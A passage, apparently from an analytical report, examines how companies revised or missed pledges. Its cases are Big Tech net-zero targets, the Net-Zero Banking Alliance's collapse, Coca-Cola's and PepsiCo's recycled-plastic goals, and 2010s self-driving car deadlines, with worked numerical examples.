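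Yet Google's operational emissions fell by 2% that year. Both figures can be right because the emissions figure is market-based, so it counts the clean electricity that Google bought under contract. The location-based method excludes those purchases. If Google's local grids had become 5% cleaner on average, its location-based emissions from electricity would still have risen by about 30% (1.37 × 0.95 ≈ 1.30). But the location-based figure is flawed too, because it gives Google no direct credit even for paying for a new wind farm.

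The choice of method made Microsoft's latest year look worse. The company paused its purchases of "unbundled" renewable energy certificates, which companies buy separately from electricity, because the ones it had been using did not add new clean power to the grid. Its scope 2 emissions then rose from about 0.3 million tonnes to 2.6 million, or from nearly 2% of its total emissions to 13%. That rise accounts for more than half of the year's total increase of 4.1 million tonnes, yet Microsoft's electricity use grew by only 24%, according to Quartz (2026). If scope 2 emissions had grown only as fast as electricity use, Microsoft's total would have risen by roughly 11% instead of 25%, and would still have been about 40% above the 2020 level.

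Microsoft can also work toward its pledge by paying others to remove carbon, for example by planting forests. In its 2025 financial year it signed contracts for 45 million tonnes. But the removals are spread over three decades, an average of 1.5 million tonnes a year, or about 7% of its current emissions.

Microsoft and Google could each get much closer to their targets by building fewer data centres. Most of the cost, C, is therefore the AI business they would give up, much as most of BP's cost was the oil it would not sell. But BP did not set the oil price, whereas Microsoft and Google decide how fast to build. Competition limits that choice, as it does when AI companies rewrite their safety policies, but the two companies are still partly responsible for the higher cost.

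Both pledges still stand. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Microsoft restated its 2030 goals in July 2026 and denied lowering its ambition, and its chief sustainability officer maintains that the carbon target is feasible. Google has been less firm. Notebookcheck reported in 2025 that Google had dropped the net-zero pledge as a tagline on its website but kept it in the appendix of its environmental report, and had reworded it on another page to sound more like a "moonshot" than a guarantee. Brandt writes that the goals are "getting harder" to reach, although S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) still describes the company as firmly committed. On current trends, both companies will probably miss their targets.

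### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The banks had made their pledge jointly through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in April 2021 with the backing of the United Nations. Its members promised to align their lending and investment with net zero emissions by 2050. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 members, which held more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

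Banks began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the American presidential election on a promise of more oil and gas production (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Some American lawmakers also alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Six large American banks left, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, followed by Canadian and Japanese lenders (Chronicle India, *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down*). The alliance softened its climate goals in 2025, but on 27 August its steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing membership with guidance that any bank could use, according to UNEP FI (2025), the United Nations body behind the alliance. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

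Departures like these can turn into an *exit cascade*, in which each departure makes staying less attractive for the remaining members. Suppose an alliance has ten banks. Each member gains $1 million for every bank in the group, because a larger group carries more weight with clients and the public. Politicians' attacks on the alliance cost $40 million in total, which the members share equally. Three American banks also face legal risks costing $7 million each, two Canadian banks face legal risks costing $3 million each, and the other five face none.

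| Members | Benefit per bank | Share of the $40 million | Left over per bank | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million | The 3 American banks (legal risk $7 million) |
| 7 | $7 million | $5.7 million | $1.3 million | The 2 Canadian banks (legal risk $3 million) |
| 5 | $5 million | $8 million | –$3 million | Everyone else |

The Canadian banks would have stayed if the Americans had, and the last five leave even though nobody has threatened them with legal action. The example assumes that the attacks continue at full strength after the Americans leave. If politicians lose interest instead, the departures may stop.

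The real departures followed a similar order. According to ESG Dive (2025), they started in the United States before spreading to Canada and beyond. A similar group for asset managers suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. But banks may also have left one after another because they were all reacting to the same election, with the most exposed going first, so we can't tell from the order alone how much each exit influenced the next.

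Free riding explains the collapse less well than political and legal pressure does. A bank that wanted to free ride would have stayed in the alliance for the good reputation and quietly kept lending to oil companies. The banks that left publicly gave up that benefit. The timing also points to political and legal pressure, since the temptation to free ride had existed since 2021 but the exodus began only after the election. The antitrust allegation was especially damaging to a joint pledge because it targeted cooperation itself. A bank could escape it by leaving the alliance, even if it kept the same climate target.

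Free riding may still have played some part. Each bank that leaves can lend to clients whom the remaining members turn away, so those members lose more business by keeping the pledge. That would give them a reason to leave even without political pressure.

The joint pledge no longer exists, but many of the banks' individual pledges may still be in place. Almost 150 banks used the alliance's guidance to set more than 500 targets for particular industries, according to UNEP FI, and leaving the alliance did not cancel them. The departures alone therefore don't show whether the banks changed their lending.

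### Did the companies say in advance what would change their plans?

In their defence, the companies argue that a sensible business changes its plans when the facts change. BP wrote in *We're confident in our IOC to IEC strategy* that it "must remain flexible" as demand and society's needs change. Bernard Looney, its chief executive in 2023, argued that the world wanted secure, affordable and low-carbon energy. In Bloomberg's *BP Is Wrong to Set Oil-Output Reduction Target, Activist Investor Bluebell Says* (2024), Giuseppe Bivona of Bluebell called it "irrational and insane" not to adapt to the true pace of the energy transition.

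This argument has some merit. BP could hardly have planned for the invasion of Ukraine. If customers still want oil, other producers may replace much of what BP leaves in the ground, in which case BP's shareholders would lose money with little benefit to the climate.

A pledge that a company keeps only while it costs little gives outsiders very little to rely on. One way to tell a reasonable change from a merely convenient one is to check whether the company stated, when it made the pledge, the conditions under which it would change course. A useful condition specifies an event that outsiders can observe and what the company will do if it happens. For example, BP could have written that it would reduce its planned production cut to 25% if the oil price averaged more than $80 a barrel for two years.

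BP's 2020 announcement fails this test. It does end with a long cautionary statement, a standard protection against lawsuits over forecasts. In it, BP warned that results could differ because of prices, demand, new laws, "wars and acts of terrorism" and dozens of other things. The list covers the war in Ukraine, but also almost anything else that could happen. BP attached a very similar list to its 2025 plan to raise output.

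In the same 2020 document, BP promised shareholders at least 60% of its surplus cash once its net debt had fallen to $35 billion, as long as it kept a strong credit rating. BP therefore knew how to write precise conditions, but it attached none to the 40% output cut. The cautionary statement listed the cut among BP's aims, which counts against the reply BP could make that it had only "expected" production to fall and that the 40% was a forecast.

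Google did somewhat better. Brandt writes that the company was clear from the start that its goals were "intentionally aspirational" and would need major advances in technology and policy. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't specify which advances or what Google would do without them, and it doesn't mention the growth of Google's own data centres. Microsoft has not changed its goal. If it misses the goal in 2030, it will find it hard to claim surprise, because it has written that it expected growth to increase its emissions.

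A joint pledge can also be conditional. Banks could agree to stay bound only as long as members together hold, say, at least 30% of the world's banking assets, much like the conditional promises AI Lab Watch suggests for AI developers. Each bank would know in advance when it was free to leave. But the threshold could also speed up a cascade of departures, because each one would bring the remaining banks closer to release.

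No company can list every event that might justify changing a pledge. When the cause was unforeseeable, outsiders can check whether the company returns to its original plan once the cause has passed. In 2023, BP justified reducing its planned cut from 40% to 25% by the need for secure and affordable energy after the invasion, and it also raised its price assumption. Two years later, its price assumption was lower after adjusting for inflation, but BP withdrew the 25% cut instead of restoring the 40% one. Its chairman cited "significant changes we have seen in energy markets" but didn't say what would have to change for BP to return to its earlier plan.

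## Recycling targets that depended on others and were repeatedly reset

In December 1990, Coca-Cola announced that it would sell drinks in the United States in bottles made with 25% recycled plastic. Its current goal is for its plastic packaging worldwide to contain 30–35% recycled plastic by 2035. In the years between, it set and replaced several other targets, as did much of the packaging industry. BP's pledge became expensive because the oil price rose later, but companies that promised to use recycled plastic were limited from the start to what others had collected, sorted and washed.

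### Coca-Cola and PepsiCo

Coca-Cola's main promises on recycled content were:

| Made | Pledge | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 25% recycled plastic in American bottles | Introduction from 1991 | Dropped in the mid-1990s |
| Early 2000s | 10% recycled plastic in North American bottles | 2005 | A lower number than in 1990, later replaced by the next target |
| Around 2010 | 25% of PET plastic from recycled or plant-based material | 2015 | Missed, at about 12% |
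| 2018 | 50% recycled material in packaging | 2030 | Revised in 2024, with the figure at about 27% |
| December 2024 | 35–40% recycled material in primary packaging, including 30–35% in plastic | 2035 | Not yet due |

The percentages are hard to compare because the scope kept changing. The first two pledges covered only North America. The third covered PET, the clear plastic used for drinks bottles, across the whole company, but it also counted new plastic made from plants. The fourth and fifth include glass and aluminium, which usually contain more recycled material than plastic does. In 2023, recycled material made up about 27% of Coca-Cola's packaging overall but only about 17% of its PET. The overall figure is above the old 25% target for plastic, but Coca-Cola had not met that target.

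In December 2024 Coca-Cola also lowered its collection goal. In 2018 it had promised that by 2030 it would collect a bottle or can for each one it sold. The new goal was 70–75% by 2035. The company dropped a third goal, set in 2022, to sell 25% of its drinks by volume in reusable packaging, such as refillable bottles, by 2030. The share was about 14% when it announced the new goals. Coca-Cola said it would continue to invest in refillable bottles where the infrastructure already existed.

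PepsiCo made similar changes. In 2021 it promised 50% recycled content in its plastic packaging by 2030, and in May 2025 it changed this to 40% or more by 2035. It also ended its goal of selling 20% of its servings in reusable packaging by 2030. It had aimed to cut virgin plastic, meaning new plastic made from fossil fuels, by 50% per serving by 2030. It now aims for an absolute cut averaging 2% a year, or about 11% over six years. An absolute target is stricter for a growing company, but the new percentage is much smaller.

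### The plastics industry's pledges of about 1990

Coca-Cola made its first promise when American local governments were starting to ban plastic packaging. Suffolk County in New York voted in 1988 to prohibit some plastic food packaging, and Minneapolis and St Paul passed restrictions the following year. Plastics makers responded with recycling targets. In 1989, eight producers of polystyrene, which is used in foam cups and takeaway boxes, founded the National Polystyrene Recycling Company, aiming to recycle 25% of polystyrene food packaging by 1995. A wider industry group then adopted the same target for plastic bottles and other rigid containers. Polystyrene recycling never came close to 25%, and the industry let the goal for rigid containers lapse in the mid-1990s.

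Much of the evidence that the pledges were meant to head off bans comes from a 2020 investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, and the television programme *Frontline*. Larry Thomas, a former head of the industry's main trade association, told the reporters that people who thought recycling was working would worry less about the environment. The reporters also found a 1974 speech in which an industry insider doubted that recycling plastic would ever pay. They traced about a dozen recycling projects the industry had publicised from 1989 onwards, all of which had closed or failed by the mid-1990s.

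*The Fraud of Plastic Recycling* (2024), by the Center for Climate Integrity, cites notes from a 1994 meeting at which an Exxon Chemical executive said the company was "committed to the activities, but not committed to the results". This describes a conduct pledge fairly exactly, but the public had heard an outcome target.

The American Chemistry Council, which represents plastics makers, called the Center's report flawed and said it relied on outdated technology. When California sued ExxonMobil in 2024 over similar allegations, the company argued that state officials had known for decades that their recycling system was ineffective and had failed to fix it. The Center also takes a side, since it supports lawsuits against oil companies, and it chose which documents to publish.

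The industry's reply about technology has some merit today, but it doesn't answer the charge about what executives believed in 1990. A better defence is that the companies could have wanted both to avoid a ban and to make recycling succeed. Ron Liesemer, whom the industry hired at the time to get recycling going, told NPR that making it work was a way to keep plastic products on the market. On this view, the industry spent real money on an effort that failed. But if the purpose was to prevent bans, the companies had little reason to continue once the threat had passed, whether or not anyone was recycling the cups.

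The documents are good evidence of motive and of private doubts. They are weaker evidence that the pledges stopped bans, although the experiments in which modest voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation suggest that they would. Legislators had other reasons to hesitate, including cost and lobbying. The recycling pledges also did not protect every product. McDonald's gave up its foam burger boxes in 1990, a year after the polystyrene makers announced their plan.

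### The Global Commitment of 2018

The largest later attempt is the Global Commitment. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity that promotes reuse and recycling, launched it with the United Nations Environment Programme in 2018. The companies that signed account for about 20% of the world's plastic packaging. They had to accept a minimum level of ambition, use common definitions and report every year (Ellen MacArthur Foundation, 2019). These rules make the results much easier to follow than those of the 1990 pledges.

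| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | Target for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin plastic used by brands and retailers | Baseline | Down 6% | Down 18% |
| Recycled content of their plastic packaging | 4.6% | 15.9% | 26% |
| Plastic packaging that is reusable, recyclable or compostable | – | About 70% | 100% |

The figures for recycled content in 2018 and 2024 come from Packaging Dive (2025). The 26% target is a weighted average of the companies' individual targets, so companies that use more plastic count for more (S&P Global, 2025). Some companies could therefore meet their own targets even if the group fell short.

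The Foundation published the closing report for the 2025 targets on 1 December 2026, according to Wright's *One year in, the 2030 Plastics Agenda is in motion* (2026). Rachal's *EMF evolves its approach to collective plastic reduction* (2026) reports that the companies' latest data suggest their use of recycled plastic is still growing and their reliance on virgin plastic is still declining. The group is very unlikely to have closed the gaps in the final year. Recycled content had risen by an average of 1.9 percentage points a year since 2018, and another year at that pace would have brought it to about 18%. Virgin plastic use had fallen by only 1.5% between 2023 and 2024.

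UNEP's *The Global Commitment 2022* (2022) had already warned that the signatories would probably miss key targets. Recycling Today reported that virgin plastic use had risen 2.5% between 2020 and 2021, and the campaign group Greenpeace declared that the voluntary commitments had failed. The organisers announced the likely miss three years early, whereas many of the companies with climate targets in Jiang and colleagues' study stopped reporting when they were behind.

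The averages hide large differences between companies. Recycling Today gives these changes in the use of virgin plastic up to 2024:

| Company | Change in virgin plastic | Target for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SC Johnson (household products) | –33% | Met a year early |
| Unilever (food, soap and cosmetics) | –23% | –50% |
| Nestlé (food) | –21% | –33% |
| L'Oréal (cosmetics) | –21% | –33% |
| Mondelez (snacks) | –5% | Met a year early |

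Unilever was on course to miss its target and Mondelez had met its own, but Unilever's percentage cut was more than four times as large. Counting targets met and missed would wrongly rank Mondelez higher, and would reward other companies for promising cuts of only 5%.

Coca-Cola used 10% more virgin plastic than in its base year, and the confectionery maker Mars used 1% more, although both had raised the recycled content of their packaging. This can happen when a company sells enough additional packaging. For example, a company that uses 100,000 tonnes of plastic, 10% of it recycled, uses 90,000 tonnes of virgin plastic. If it doubles the recycled share to 20% but its total grows to 125,000 tonnes, it uses 100,000 tonnes of virgin plastic, or 11% more than before. A company can therefore meet a target for recycled content while using more virgin plastic, just as it can meet an intensity target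 for emissions while emitting more.

### Did signing make a difference?

Between 2018 and 2024, virgin plastic use fell 6% among the brands and retailers that had signed and rose 13% in the global market. The market figure appears to include the signatories, so the gap between them and everyone else would be larger than these figures show. If signatories accounted for 20% of virgin plastic use in 2018, and all of them cut their use by 6%, everyone else's use must have risen by about 18% for the total to rise 13%.

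The Ellen MacArthur Foundation's *2030 Plastics Agenda for Business* (2025) credits targets and transparent reporting with spurring the signatories' progress, and estimates that they avoided 14 million tonnes of virgin plastic. That estimate depends on how much they would have used without the pledge. Companies chose whether to sign, and those that already expected to cut their plastic, or feared that European governments would soon make them, had the most reason to do so. Many signatories are also multinationals with large sales in Europe and North America, where demand for packaged goods grows slowly, so their plastic use would probably have risen less than the world average anyway.

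The figures for recycled content are more persuasive. In 2018 the recycled share was 4.6% for the signatories and 3.4% for the global market. By 2024 it had risen by 11.3 percentage points for the signatories and 0.8 for the market. It is harder to attribute this gap to slow sales growth, since growth alone doesn't change the recycled share. The signatories may still have been the companies that already planned to buy more recycled plastic. To test whether the pledge itself made a difference, a researcher would need a matched comparison like the one Dietz and Hastreiter made for net zero pledges.

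Even if the pledge led signatories to buy more recycled plastic, the world may not have used correspondingly less virgin plastic. Clothing and carpet makers also use recycled PET. When a drinks company outbids a carpet maker for a tonne of it, the carpet maker may buy a tonne of virgin plastic instead. The environmental gain comes from additional collection and recycling, which higher demand encourages but doesn't guarantee. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation (2024) put the growth in signatories' use of recycled plastic at nearly 2 million tonnes a year, but some of that plastic might otherwise have gone to other buyers.

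The Foundation complained in its 2025 report that companies that signed the pledge faced the closest scrutiny, while the other 80% of the market did worse on average and largely escaped public attention. The expected penalty in the keeping condition, p × L, applies only to companies that have pledged, so a company that expects to struggle can avoid it by not signing.

### Expensive, scarce and hard to recycle

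Recycled plastic often costs more than virgin plastic. Recyclers have to pay for collection, sorting and washing whatever the oil price is, whereas virgin plastic gets cheaper when oil and gas do. A low oil price therefore makes it expensive for a company to keep a promise to buy recycled plastic, just as a high one made it expensive for BP to keep its pledge.

In Europe, the market analysts ICIS (2026) found that pellets of one high-quality recycled plastic, used for milk and shampoo bottles, have cost about €400 to €1,100 a tonne more than the virgin equivalent since 2021. A company that uses 100,000 tonnes of this plastic a year and raises the recycled share from 10% to 25% would need another 15,000 tonnes of recycled material, adding €6 million to €16.5 million to its annual costs. But the price of one recycled plastic used for film moved between a premium and a discount over the same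 period.

The extra cost per product is small. A 40-gram shampoo bottle with 25% recycled content contains 10 grams of recycled plastic, which at those prices adds between 0.4 and 1.1 cents. Few shoppers would notice, but a manager with a packaging budget would, particularly if competitors had made no pledge and were buying the cheaper material. So it is more accurate to say that many companies were unwilling to pay for recycled plastic than that they couldn't afford it.

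Money alone, however, cannot get every company to its target when there isn't enough material. In a market where the same amount of packaging is sold each year, and without imports or stocks,

average recycled content ≤ c × y × s

where c is the share of packaging that is collected for recycling, y the share of the collected weight that survives sorting and cleaning, and s the share of the resulting material that goes back into packaging. The American Environmental Protection Agency estimated that 29% of PET bottles and jars were recycled in 2018. If 80% of that weight survived and all of it went into new bottles, the average bottle could contain at most 0.29 × 0.8 = 23% recycled plastic. If half went into carpets and clothing, the limit would be about 12%.

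One company can exceed the limit by outbidding the others for recycled plastic, but they cannot all do so. For every bottle to contain 50% recycled plastic, collectors would have to recover at least 62.5% of bottles, even if all the recycled material went back into bottles. If half of it went to other industries, collectors would have to recover 125% of the bottles sold, which is impossible.

Some companies met their targets. Diageo, which makes spirits and beer, reported 43% recycled content in its plastic packaging against a target of 40%, and SC Johnson reached its target of 25%. Diageo sells most of its drinks in glass, so it needs far less recycled plastic than Coca-Cola. Food packaging is harder, because the recycled plastic must be clean enough to touch food. The packaging makers Mondi and SIG complained of a shortage of such material in the United States, according to Packaging Insights'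 *November in review* (2026). Chemical recycling, which breaks plastic down into simpler substances and rebuilds it, supplies more food-safe material, but both companies raised doubts about its cost and acceptance.

Packaging also has to be recyclable in practice. The Foundation normally counts a type of packaging as recyclable only if it already has a recycling rate of at least 30% across regions that together have 400 million inhabitants. A company can redesign a bottle by itself, for example by removing a dye or label that spoils the recycled material, but it needs others to provide the lorries, sorting plants and buyers required to recycle the bottle.

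Flexible packaging, such as crisp packets and sachets, is the hardest kind to collect and recycle. It often consists of several thin layers of different materials that recyclers cannot easily separate, and each piece weighs very little. A waste picker paid by weight would have to gather about 500,000 two-gram sachets to make a tonne, compared with 40,000 bottles weighing 25 grams each. The Foundation lists flexible packaging, expanding reuse, and building collection and recycling systems among the barriers that no company can overcome alone.

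That is true, but the companies had some influence over these conditions. Deposit schemes, in which customers get a small sum back when they return a bottle, raise collection rates considerably. Beverage companies, including Coca-Cola, spent decades opposing laws to introduce them in the United States. A company that helped block such a law can less credibly blame poor collection for missing its target. A lack of recycling plants is also a poor excuse for using more virgin plastic, since a company can use lighter packaging or offer refills, although refills need shops and customers to cooperate.

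### The US Plastics Pact

The US Plastics Pact, a national version of the Global Commitment, began in 2020 with goals for 2025. Its members aimed to make all their plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable, to raise its average content of recycled or responsibly sourced plant-based material to 30%, and to get half of plastic packaging recycled or composted. In 2024, the Pact published a new plan that kept these goals but moved the deadline to 2030, and added a goal on reuse. Under the definitions used here, the original pledge counts as revised.

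Several of the largest members, including Walmart, Nestlé, Mars, Mondelez and L'Oréal, left around the beginning of 2025. Leaving didn't automatically cancel their own targets, just as it didn't for the banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Later that year, Nestlé and L'Oréal publicly supported the Foundation's agenda for 2030.

Among the remaining members, the share of packaging that was reusable, recyclable or compostable rose from 50% to 54%, and the share of recycled or plant-based material rose from 11% to 14%, according to the U.S. Plastics Pact's *U.S. Pact 2024-25 Impact Report*. To reach the 2030 targets, members need to gain about 7.7 percentage points a year on the first measure and 2.7 on the second. At the latest pace, they would reach the second target but miss the first by a wide margin.

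But that pace may partly reflect which companies left. Suppose a pact has ten members of equal size. Eight use 12.5% recycled plastic and two use 5%, so the average is 11%. If those two leave, the average rises to 12.5% although no company uses more recycled plastic than before. If two of the better members leave instead, the average falls. The U.S. Plastics Pact (2026) acknowledges that changes in membership affect its data and the tonnage it reports. A fairer measure of progress would include only the companies that were members in both years.

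### Lower targets and self-set goals

In 2019 Unilever promised to halve its use of virgin plastic by 2025. In April 2024 it replaced this with a cut of 30% by 2026 and 40% by 2028, and it fell well short of the original target. It also moved its deadline for making all its plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable from 2025 to 2030 for rigid packaging and 2035 for flexible packaging. Unilever can reasonably argue that flexible packaging needs more time.

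Unilever did better with a promise it could keep mainly by buying recycled plastic. It reported that recycled plastic made up 25% of its plastic packaging in 2025, as it had promised, according to Recycling Today. Graham Forbes of Greenpeace responded by asking how the company would end its reliance on sachets, which it sells in large numbers in poorer countries. A company can raise its average recycled content by using more recycled plastic in bottles without changing its sachets.

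The Global Commitment has become looser. In its new phase, the Foundation has made cutting virgin plastic the main goal for brands and retailers, but signatories set their own targets and report against them individually, Rachal writes. The goals already differ widely. L'Oréal aims to halve its use of virgin plastic in product packaging by 2030 from its 2019 level, and SC Johnson aims for a 55% cut from its 2018 level. The French supermarket chain Carrefour has promised to cut its own-brand single-use packaging by 10%, or about 15,000 tonnes.

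Self-set goals suit companies that sell very different things, and they may be more honest than a common target that most signatories have no plan to reach. They also make it easier to succeed by promising little. SC Johnson met its 2025 goals a year early, but its chief executive, Fisk Johnson, said in a news release that voluntary measures "can only go so far", according to Recycling Today. He called for a federal law that would make companies, including his own, help pay for collecting and recycling their packaging.

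## Self-driving deadlines: forecasts presented as promises

Coca-Cola needed recycled plastic that others had collected, but the material existed. When Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars carrying passengers in 2021, nobody had built a car that could safely carry the public without a driver. Carmakers and technology companies made many such forecasts in the 2010s, and most of the products weren't ready by the forecast date. Driverless taxis eventually arrived. By September 2026, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, was carrying passengers in 14 cities.

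### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Companies have used the term "self-driving" both for cars that need a driver and for cars that don't. SAE International, an engineering standards body, distinguishes six levels of automation:

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help at most | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Do the rest |
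| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions, such as slow motorway traffic | Take over when the car signals |
| 4 | Drives itself within a set area or set conditions | Nothing, inside those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

Up to level 2, the driver is responsible for the driving, however much the car helps. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system can steer, brake and follow a route, but the driver has to supervise it, so it counts as level 2. A taxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel is level 4. No system had reached level 5 as of March 2024, according to The Week.

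### Eight forecasts and their outcomes

| Made | Company | Wording | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google | "count on one hand the number of years" until people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | About two years late, and at first only in some suburbs of Phoenix |
| August 2016 | Ford | "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021" | 2021 | Missed; Ford stopped funding the developer in 2022 |
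| September 2016 | Lyft | "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" | 2021 | Missed; Lyft sold its self-driving unit |
| October 2016 | Tesla | "a demonstration drive of full autonomy all the way from LA to New York" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2017 | Baidu | "fully autonomous driving capabilities on highways and open city roads over time by 2020" | 2020 | Missed; still in limited testing in 2021 |
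| November 2017 | GM | "ready to deploy this technology, in large scale, in the most complex environments" | 2019 | Missed; about 100 cars in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | "up to 20,000 I-PACEs to Waymo's fleet in the next few years", enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Far short; about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026 |
| April 2019 | Tesla | "more than one million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed; first robotaxi service in 2025 |

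Ford made the most definite forecast, in a press release that gave the year, the scale and the level of automation (level 4), as reproduced by Electrek (2016). GM's president, Dan Ammann, said the company would be ready "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. Outsiders couldn't observe that rate, so they couldn't tell in 2018 whether the forecast still held. The Chinese search company Baidu planned to introduce its technology "gradually" (Electric Cars Report, 2017), so even a small trial might have counted as meeting that plan.

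Waymo (2018) gave only a maximum, "up to" 20,000 cars. Its partner Jaguar Land Rover (2018) was more specific about the timing, expecting to build that many in the first two years of production. Google's forecast was looser still. Its co-founder, Sergey Brin, made it when California's governor signed a law on testing self-driving cars, and he expected Google employees to try the cars first (Mountain View Voice, 2012). Lyft's forecast came from an essay by its president, John Zimmer, who also thought personal car ownership would be a thing of the past by 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*.

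In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast a self-driving trip from Los Angeles to New York (AutoTrader.ca, 2016). He kept giving new dates over the next few years, several about a year away or less, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. In February 2018 he expected the trip in "three months, six months at the outside", and that November he thought Tesla would reach full self-driving in 2019. In April 2019 he was "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis the next year, though not everywhere, because some regulators would not have approved them yet (The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs*, 2019).

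Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis can also be read more modestly. Fortune (2019) reported that he expected a million cars to have the technology by mid-2020, ready for Tesla to switch on later that year. Tesla missed this target too, because it did not deliver the software that would have let those cars drive without supervision.

Honda came much closer to meeting a more modest forecast. In 2017 it expected to sell a level 3 car by 2020, and the car went on sale in March 2021, which Gizmodo Australia counted as about three months late.

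Several companies sold or ended their self-driving projects. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and Lyft had sold its own to Toyota by 2021. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing their driverless technology, and it closed. Both carmakers turned to automation levels 2 and 3 instead, according to The Conversation. Apple ended its car project in early 2024, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis of its subsidiary Cruise that December.

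### Why the dates slipped

Engineers automated ordinary driving fairly quickly. Staying in a lane, keeping a distance and stopping at red lights come up on every trip, so test cars soon gathered plenty of examples. "I think we can get 80% of the way there very, very quickly," said Nick Rogers, head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, in Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*. The rest consists of rare situations, but there are so many different kinds that cars often encounter one.

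An invented example shows why they take so long. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It then meets an unusual situation of some kind every 1,000 miles. Suppose also that engineers permanently solve each kind the first time one of their cars meets it. After m million miles, the share of kinds that the fleet has never met is

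e^(–m/10).

After 5 million miles this is e^(–0.5), or about 61%. The fleet still meets a new kind of situation about every 1,650 miles, so 100 taxis each driving 100 miles a day would meet about six new kinds daily. The fleet would need to drive about 46 million miles to meet 99% of the kinds. When Cruise (2022) asked California for permission to expand, it reported nearly 5 million miles, including more than 600,000 without a driver.

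Real engineers can do better than this. Software that has learned to avoid a dog may also avoid a deer, and engineers can simulate situations that no car has encountered. They can also do worse, since a fix may fail or cause problems elsewhere.

Some of the accidents fit this pattern. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road pushing a bicycle with bags on its handlebars. The car's software apparently could not interpret that combination of objects. In 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi tried to pull over, which is normally sensible after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's permit for driverless operation soon afterwards. The Week reported that San Francisco's fire department recorded 55 incidents in six months in which self-driving cars interfered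 with rescue work, including one in which a car stopped on a fire hose.

Companies also had to show that a car was safe enough. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 300 million miles without one before its operator could be 95% confident that its fatal crash rate was no higher than theirs. Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner but are an imperfect guide to fatal ones. Ziv Binyamini, whose company sells a method of validating tests, told Autocar in 2019 that developers "don't know when they're done".

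The companies that launched driverless services restricted where and how the cars drove. Ford's partner Argo AI had already scaled back its plan by 2019, when its chief executive wrote that the car would operate only in a specific part of a city, with a limited top speed, and would not be for sale. Cruise began on simple streets and later asked to run all day at up to 35 miles an hour. Regulation caused some of the delay. *Lofty promises for autonomous cars unfulfilled* (Olinga, 2019) reports that about 40 American states allowed only testing that year. But permission to carry passengers would not have helped a company whose car was not ready.

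### Why executives kept giving dates

Companies hoped driverless cars would bring in very large revenues. GM's Ammann told investors in 2017 that one car could eventually bring in "several hundred thousands of dollars" over its life, compared with about $30,000 for an ordinary GM car (Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017)). A company that named no date risked appearing to lag its rivals. According to Autocar, Bernstein Research analyst Max Warburton wrote that repeatedly being told they were "dinosaurs" had worn down carmakers' leaders. From 2010 to 2021, car and technology companies spent an estimated $100 billion on driverless vehicles.

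Executives may also hope that announcing a date will raise the share price, though it doesn't always. Tesla's shares fell 3.9% on the day of the million-robotaxi forecast, and Fortune described investors as "clearly skeptical". A single day's movement is weak evidence of the longer-term effect of such forecasts.

Announcing dates probably also helped companies recruit staff and attract partners. Ford announced its 2021 deadline alongside plans to double its Silicon Valley staff and to invest in or work with four start-ups. An engineer choosing between employers has reason to prefer the one that expects to launch soon. Lyft repeated Zimmer's five-year forecast in slides that invited developers of self-driving cars to connect to its network, using a prediction of huge demand as part of the sales pitch.

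Tesla also sold the software before it existed. In 2019 the car historian Dan Albert told Olinga that customers who had paid $3,500 in advance had effectively given the company "a no-interest loan". At 5% interest, borrowing that much for five years would cost about $970, or $97 million for 100,000 customers. By early 2023 the software cost $15,000, and buyers had to acknowledge that it was unfinished. Customers had more reason to pay in advance if they expected the finished version within a year.

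As with climate targets, companies gained many of these benefits when they announced a date, so they had a reason to name an early one whether or not they could meet it.

### Honest optimism or deliberate overstatement

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named it in the 1970s, argued that people forecast from the steps in their own plan and neglect how long comparable projects took. Self-driving companies could compare their plans with Google's project, which began in 2009 and still had no driverless service for the public in 2016. A company that promised a large fleet within five years was therefore assuming that it could move much faster than one of the field's leaders had.

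Early progress makes this error more tempting. If engineers solve common situations first, a manager who assumes the early rate of improvement will continue will expect the car too soon. Ammann's condition about the "current rate of change" suggests he reasoned this way, and Tesla told California regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

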